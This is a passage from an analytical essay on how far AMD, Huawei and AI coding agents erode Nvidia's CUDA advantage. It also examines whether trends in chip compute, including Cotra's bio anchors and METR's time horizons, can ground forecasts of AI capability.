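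Translation got most programs running, but often slowly. The AMD chip issues each instruction to 64 threads and Nvidia's to 32, so kernels written for groups of 32 waste some of the AMD chip's capacity. The AMD chip also consists of eight separate pieces of silicon that have to coordinate whenever threads update the same number in memory. Kernels that made many of these updates could run over ten times slower than on Nvidia's B200.

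One such kernel counted invalid entries in a table, and each thread that found any added its count directly to a single total. The engineers rewrote it so that each block first adds up its threads' counts in shared memory and then updates the total once. When a tenth of the entries were invalid, the new kernel was over four times faster.

AMD's version of NCCL was at first half as fast as Nvidia's, partly because it sent data in 128-byte units, which AMD's 64-byte cache lines split in two. Fixing this and other problems brought it within 10–15% of NCCL's speed.

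Meta then trained ten of its production models on equal numbers of AMD and Nvidia GPUs, from 8 to 128 at a time. On average, the AMD chips ran at 101% of the B200's speed, ranging from 82% to 130% depending on the model. The comparison somewhat favors AMD because Meta limited the B200 to 750 watts so that air could cool it, but gave the MI350X 1,000 watts. By those limits, the B200 did about 30% more training per watt. Meta still found the AMD chips cheaper overall because electricity is a small part of the cost.

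The result may not carry over to large language models. They spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, which still took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the AMD chip. Some of that gap comes from a number format that the AMD chip has to emulate, but developers usually train language models in other formats. Peddie reports that AMD's MI355X, a liquid-cooled version of the same design with a higher power limit, came within about 5–6% of the B200 on two language-model tasks in the June 2026 round of the MLPerf industry benchmark.

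Meta has also trained language models on over 2,000 MI350X GPUs but has not yet published a detailed comparison. The most informative comparison would train the same large language model to the same quality on several thousand GPUs from AMD and several thousand from Nvidia, then compare the total costs, including engineers' time. If AMD's total were within about 10% of Nvidia's, it would be hard to argue that large companies still need CUDA for training.

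### Why portable code can still be slow

Compilers offer another way to avoid CUDA. In Triton, a language from OpenAI, the programmer describes operations on whole tiles of data, and the compiler divides the work among threads. The same source code can then run on both Nvidia and AMD chips.

A Triton program that runs on both Nvidia and AMD chips may not run well on both. Zhang and colleagues raised the speed of a Triton kernel that processes users' past activity from 45 to 145 TFLOP/s (trillion floating-point operations per second) on an AMD chip, mostly by changing the size of the tiles and how the chip schedules them. The kernel already gave correct results before these changes, and after them it ran faster on the AMD chip than on Nvidia's B200.

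PyTorch has its own compiler, which also produces Triton code, and its developers spent years tuning it for Nvidia. Even after Meta's improvements, the kernels the compiler generated for a transformer, the type of network behind language models, ran 30% slower on AMD. Someone who simply installs PyTorch on an AMD machine may therefore lose speed without seeing an error message.

Luminal, the start-up in Wheatley's article, is trying to automate this tuning. Its compiler generates many versions of a program, times each one on the target chip and keeps the fastest.

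Benchmarks of kernel writing should test speed and correctness together. KernelBench, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2025, counts a kernel as a success only if its output is correct and it runs faster than PyTorch's version by a chosen factor. But a slow PyTorch version on AMD is easier to beat than a fast one on Nvidia, so a fair test of CUDA's advantage would also need to compare each kernel's speed with the theoretical maximum for its chip.

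### Inference is easier to move

Training has to pass errors backwards and keep many GPUs exchanging data in step. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers also try far more models than they release, and can't tune each one by hand. By contrast, a company that serves one popular model to millions of people can justify tuning it for a particular chip.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, already handles substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, and it published the code in December 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over a two-hour period, the median wait for the first word was 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second.

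The wait is short partly because the chips had little new text to process. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, but the system had already processed 97.2% of those tokens in earlier requests and saved the results, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report. That leaves about 2,800 new tokens per request. Each card handled 930,000 input tokens per second counting the saved ones, and 26,000 without them.

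This is strong evidence that a large service can run without CUDA. It doesn't show whether Huawei's chips are as fast or as cheap as Nvidia's, because DeepSeek gave no matching figures for Nvidia. Outsiders could produce those figures, since the published code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. They would need to run the same model on both companies' chips and send the same requests, with the cache switched off in some tests.

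### AI agents that write GPU code

Jeremy Nixon, founder of the start-up Infinity, claimed that the company had used AI agents to build a CUDA-like software stack in ten hours for a chip made by another start-up, d-Matrix. Business Insider reported the claim in August 2026, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026). Infinity had announced $15 million in funding two weeks earlier, according to Dina's *Infinity raises $15M to make any AI chip inference-ready* (2026).

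The test behind the claim was narrower than replacing CUDA. d-Matrix's *Advancing Full-Model AI Inference on Corsair with Infinity* (2026) reports that Infinity got Qwen3, an openly available language model, to run on d-Matrix's Corsair chip. Matrix multiplication worked across the chip's 32 compute units within hours, and the whole model ran within days. The ten hours probably refers to the matrix multiplication stage.

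This is still impressive, because Corsair has its own instruction set and no existing model code to copy from. But d-Matrix gives no speeds, and the chip is for inference only. d-Matrix also describes nothing comparable to CUDA's debuggers or its support for training across thousands of GPUs.

Anthropic has described similar work on AMD's chips. At an AMD event in July 2026, Anthropic executive Tom Brown said one engineer had left Claude to adapt a model to the MI355 over a weekend. He said the model was running by Monday and had become faster throughout the weekend. Anthropic also plans to install 2 gigawatts of AMD systems, according to 李's *一周末打通AMD全套适配*.

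In November the company gave investors more detail. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports that onboarding took about three days, compared with up to 12 months previously. The work covered prompt processing for one internal model and reached a usable speed, according to 新浪网's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026). Prompt processing, the stage in which a model reads its input, uses each weight for many tokens at once, so it suits GPUs well. Generating the reply one token at a time is a separate programming problem.

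Chris Lattner, who runs the AI software company Modular, told Business Insider that the excitement has some basis but is greatly exaggerated. He argues that writing code is a small part of the job compared with making it fast enough for production, and that agents have few public examples of chip software to learn from.

Meta's results partly address Lattner's objection. Its engineers wrote down their methods for tuning AMD kernels and gave them to agents, which succeeded on over 80% of several dozen production kernels and cut development time by about a factor of ten. In one case, an agent made a kernel 2.3 times faster, which made the whole model train 25% faster. The agents were speeding up programs in daily use, which Lattner considers the hard part of the job. But they had instructions from experts, and a company without such experts might do worse.

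AI agents can even replace much of CUDA on Nvidia's own chips. *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* (Stapleton, 2026) describes how one engineer used them to write a substitute for Nvidia's compiler and libraries on a small desktop machine. Less than four weeks after its first working kernel, the software was running a language model with 35 billion parameters. It still relies on Nvidia's firmware and on the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. It works on only one Nvidia chip, so it doesn't help customers leave Nvidia, but it suggests that the sheer amount of code in CUDA no longer protects Nvidia much.

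Buck, by contrast, told Computer Weekly that agents are speeding up CUDA's adoption because they can call on its libraries instead of writing everything themselves. Bing Xu, a former Nvidia employee who founded the start-up INT21, says agents produce code faster than anyone can check it. CUDA has the best tools for checking code, so it may be the easiest platform for agents to work on.

That is an advantage, but agents probably help Nvidia's rivals more, because a kernel that nobody has tuned has more room for improvement than one Nvidia's engineers have worked on for years. Researchers could test this by giving the same agents a fixed budget to adapt each major new model to Nvidia, AMD and Amazon chips, and tracking the differences in speed over a year or two. Buck's case would look much stronger if Nvidia's lead stayed the same or grew.

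Agents may also change which tools are worth building. In *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, Barber (2026) asks whether anyone still needs a compiler if agents can tune programs directly for the hardware. The developers of TVM, an open-source compiler that supports many chips, think compilers are still needed because agents search by trial and error, which costs money, and shared tools save each agent from starting from scratch.

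### What ordinary users can do

A university group can't do what Meta did. The paper by Zhang and colleagues has more than 50 authors, including several AMD employees who could change the company's libraries. But the team contributed its improvements to PyTorch, Triton and ROCm, so smaller users will get some of the benefit for free.

Amazon has had trouble winning those users over. According to 凤凰网, Business Insider reported that internal Amazon documents describe CUDA as a major obstacle to adoption of the company's Trainium and Inferentia chips. This is some of the best evidence for lock-in, because Amazon had no reason to exaggerate CUDA's strength to its own staff. Anthropic's use of Trainium is consistent with this, since a large AI company can pay engineers to adapt its software and most of Amazon's customers can't.

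Dina cites an estimate that Nvidia has 80% of the market for AI chips in data centres, and attributes this to the convenience of CUDA. But faster chips or better supply could also explain this share. Figures for each brand's installed computing power, divided by type of owner and by training or inference, would at least show whether small customers stay with Nvidia more than large ones do.

A better, more direct test would be to pick a few hundred PyTorch projects at random from public code, run them unchanged on AMD and Nvidia machines of similar price, and record how many fail on AMD and how much slower the rest run. Repeating the test after giving a coding agent a day to fix each project would show how much of the remaining dependence on CUDA an ordinary user could now remove.

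## Can AI forecasts rest on the record of Nvidia's chips?

Training on GPUs made it easy to estimate a neural network's training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. An outsider can work out a rough figure from the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the training run. Forecasters assembled these estimates into trends, and some used the trends to predict when AI would reach human ability.

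Trends in chip prices and spending have predicted fairly well how much computing power developers would have a few years later, but they have poorly predicted what AI could do with it. This is mainly because algorithms improved much faster than the best-known forecast assumed.

### Counting AlexNet's FLOP

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated AlexNet's training compute in two ways. The first starts from the hardware. Krizhevsky's two GTX 580 cards had a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second each, and training took about five and a half days, or 475,200 seconds. OpenAI assumed a utilization of 33%, based on its own experience:

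2 × (1.58 × 10¹²) × 475,200 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The second method counts the arithmetic in the network. AlexNet does about 0.75 billion multiplications and as many additions to classify one image, or 1.5 billion FLOP. Training also has to pass the errors backwards, which takes about twice as much work again, so the total per image triples. Krizhevsky's program went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

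(1.5 × 10⁹) × 3 × (1.2 × 10⁶) × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, slightly less than the product of its own inputs. The two cards could have done 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at peak speed in the same time, so AlexNet's actual utilization was about 32%.

The 33% assumption fits other models less well. The same division, using details OpenAI lists, gives about 60% for Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system, and about 24% for Neural Architecture Search, a project that trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design. That project ran on K40 cards, on which cuDNN reached 23–35% of peak. A flat 33% would therefore have been too low by almost half for Deep Speech 2 and too high by about 40% for Neural Architecture Search. OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three, which is good enough for a trend that spans a factor of 300,000. Both methods also need details that the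 leading companies now seldom publish.

### Four trends and what became of them

OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017. Doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase. OpenAI thought the trend might last several more years.

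*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, published in 2022 by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, estimated slower growth, based on 123 notable systems. Training compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months after that. From late 2015, the largest models formed a separate group, whose compute started far higher but doubled only about every ten months. The six-month figure, equivalent to fourfold growth a year, held up fairly well. In 2024 Epoch AI, the research group that Sevilla directs, estimated that the compute used to train leading models was still growing four- to fivefold a year.

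Also in 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found that across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, or grew 32% a year. That is far too slow to sustain OpenAI's trend. If compute grows tenfold a year and each dollar buys 32% more of it, the hardware cost of the largest run grows about 7.6-fold a year. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the biggest runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars, and that the world's yearly hardware budget was $1 trillion. Starting from $5 million in 2018, a single run would have needed that whole budget by about 2024.

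More recent chips give some reason to think price-performance has improved no faster since. Epoch AI's chip data list Nvidia's A100 at $12,000 and its successor, the H100, at $25,000. The H100 does 3.2 times as many 8-bit operations per second, so a buyer got only 1.5 times as many per dollar after about two and a half years. One pair of chips is weak evidence, and strong demand probably let Nvidia charge more.

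Most of the growth in compute has come from spending. Nvidia's revenue from computing products for data centres rose ninefold, from $11.3 billion in its 2023 fiscal year to $102.3 billion two years later, according to Epoch AI. No one could have predicted that increase from the history of chip prices.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used trends like these to forecast when a machine could match the human brain's abilities. She took about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as a central guess at the brain's computation, then considered several hypotheses about how much compute training such a machine would need. These ranged from the computation one brain does while growing up, 10²⁴ FLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years), to that of all the brains in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She projected chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress to estimate when somebody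 could afford each amount, and weighted the hypotheses by how plausible she found them, which gave a forecast centred on about 2050.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, concludes that most of Cotra's disputed assumptions proved right but that the date she forecast no longer looks plausible. She was close on spending and FLOP per dollar. She was wrong about algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year; the retrospective puts the real rate at about 200%. Over six years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 5, and 200% a year to a factor of about 730.

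Her low figure came mostly from OpenAI's research on the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier, and compute requirements fell relatively slowly in image classification. The same research found that the compute needed to match another image classifier, ResNet-50, halved every 17 months. In translation, a newer type of network needed 61 times less compute than one from three years earlier, a halving about every six months. Anyone who had used translation as the benchmark in 2020 would have forecast a much earlier date from the same chips.

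### What a count of chips misses

Software can also get more out of chips that are already running. The fourfold gain on DeepSeek-R1 that Ian Buck reported equals two doublings of computing power, but a forecaster counting GB200 systems would have seen no change. Buck told Computer Weekly that the team made 38 major optimisations. Some were kernel fusions, which combine several kernels into one so that intermediate results stay on the chip. Buck didn't say how much of the gain came from the switch to four-bit numbers. The gain was in inference, so it doesn't show that training has similar room for improvement.

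Changes in number format make chip speeds harder to compare over time. AlexNet's cards calculated with 32-bit numbers, and chips have since moved to 16, 8 and 4 bits. Each halving roughly doubles the peak speed, because the same circuits and memory can handle twice as many numbers. Nvidia rates one version of the H100 at 67 TFLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 1,979 TFLOP/s for 8-bit matrix multiplication, so two correct figures for its speed can differ by a factor of about 30.

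Buck said that CUDA 1.0 code runs "a million times faster" on Nvidia's latest architecture, but no single chip comes near that gain in peak 32-bit arithmetic speed. The H100's peak is 116 times that of the 8800 Ultra, and newer chips are faster than the H100.

The gains from smaller number formats can't go on for long. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Epoch AI found that past formats took three to four years to spread widely, so some of the benefit of four-bit numbers may still be to come.

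Peak speed is also a poor measure for work that depends on memory speed. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export limits, counts as 0.15 of an H100 in Epoch's data, but its memory delivers 4 TB/s, compared with 3.35 TB/s for the H100. Generating text one token at a time depends mostly on memory speed, so an H20 can be far more useful for that job than 0.15 of an H100.

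### Why chips and time horizons grow at different rates

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months, down from about sixfold a year in 2023. A month later, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found that time horizons were doubling much faster, about every 3.6 months.

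A time horizon is a measure of task difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled people first do each task, mostly in software, while METR records how long they take. A curve then relates those times to a model's success rate. If a task takes a person time t, the curve gives the model a success probability of

1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that the model works for eight hours. It usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

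Epoch's nine months is only one of several growth rates for computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measured the capacity to run AI agents, which benefits from faster memory and other improvements that peak FLOP/s leaves out. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, followed one company's spending from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. The table converts these and other figures to the same units:

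| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Computing power of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute, since 2023 | 4× | 6 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents, over one year | 4.6× | 5.5 months |
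| METR's time horizons | 10× | 3.6 months |

Horizons could grow faster than the world's chip capacity even without better algorithms. Horizons are measured in hours of human work and compute in FLOP, and one doesn't convert to the other at a fixed rate. If horizons happened to rise with compute to the power of 2.5, a nine-month doubling of compute would by itself produce a 3.6-month doubling of horizons. The chip figure also covers the whole world, while a horizon describes one model from one company, whose computing power may be growing faster than the total.

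The gap rules out the simplest forecast, that abilities measured this way will double only as often as chip sales do. Under that forecast, horizons would grow 2.5-fold in a year instead of tenfold.

METR's rate is also somewhat uncertain. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in those human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

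Gains of the same multiple may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The doubling time can stay steady even when the underlying ability starts growing much faster or slower.

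### How current forecasts use compute

Newer forecasts treat compute as one input among several. The AI Futures Model, from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get "effective compute", and links this measure to METR's time horizons. In the model, researchers' labour and the chips available for experiments determine how fast software improves. METR reported in February 2026 that one of its researchers had published a simplified version, which forecasts when AI will do nearly all AI research.

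Cotra has also begun forecasting time horizons directly. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote a post called *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, so her original median was close.

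A forecasting model that takes a quantity of computation as its input works the same way whoever made the chips, but its data must cover every maker. Extrapolating from Nvidia's sales alone would miss a large part of the supply. Epoch AI's data also cover Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. To add the chips together, it divides each one's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. Nvidia had just over 60% of the total in January 2026. Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, then doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

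Including other companies' chips makes the record more complete but less certain. Epoch infers Nvidia's sales from the company's revenue and prices, and estimates that it sold between 676,000 and 930,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024. Amazon publishes less, and Epoch calls some of its estimates for Amazon's chips "more speculative".

### Can the growth continue?

Spending has driven most of the growth, so a shortage of money could end it well before physical limits do. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace.

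Demand gives them a reason to do so. Sevilla estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The forecast depends on whether customers will pay enough for those tokens to cover the debt.

Chip sales should give an early warning. Epoch found some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, but it was not statistically significant. It may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which were not yet in the sales figures in July. If growth is still well below 2.5-fold after a full year of Rubin sales, a lull between chip generations will no longer explain the slowdown.

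### Does compute predict capability?

More compute has generally produced better models, but forecasters need to know how much better, and at which tasks. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In its November tests, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

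Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would put them about 18 months behind the extrapolation. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly, which would mean the delay is getting longer.

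AI may also be changing the relationship between compute and progress by doing some of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably caused most of the speedup. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the finding is right, past rates of algorithmic progress are too low to use in forecasts. Chips would still matter, since the AI systems doing the research run on them.

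Developers could separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms and data by training a current model design with the compute used for a 2023 model, then comparing the two models on the same tasks. The difference would show how much algorithms and data had contributed, and the experiment would cost a small fraction of what a new leading model costs. Repeating the training with several larger amounts of compute would show how much each doubling adds to the time horizon, which forecasters now have to guess.

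A slowdown in chip sales would provide a rougher test without anyone having to arrange one. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months for a year or two after compute growth clearly slowed at the leading companies, forecasters would have good reason to give chips less weight. If horizon growth slowed soon after compute growth did, Cotra's basic approach would look sounder than the date she forecast.
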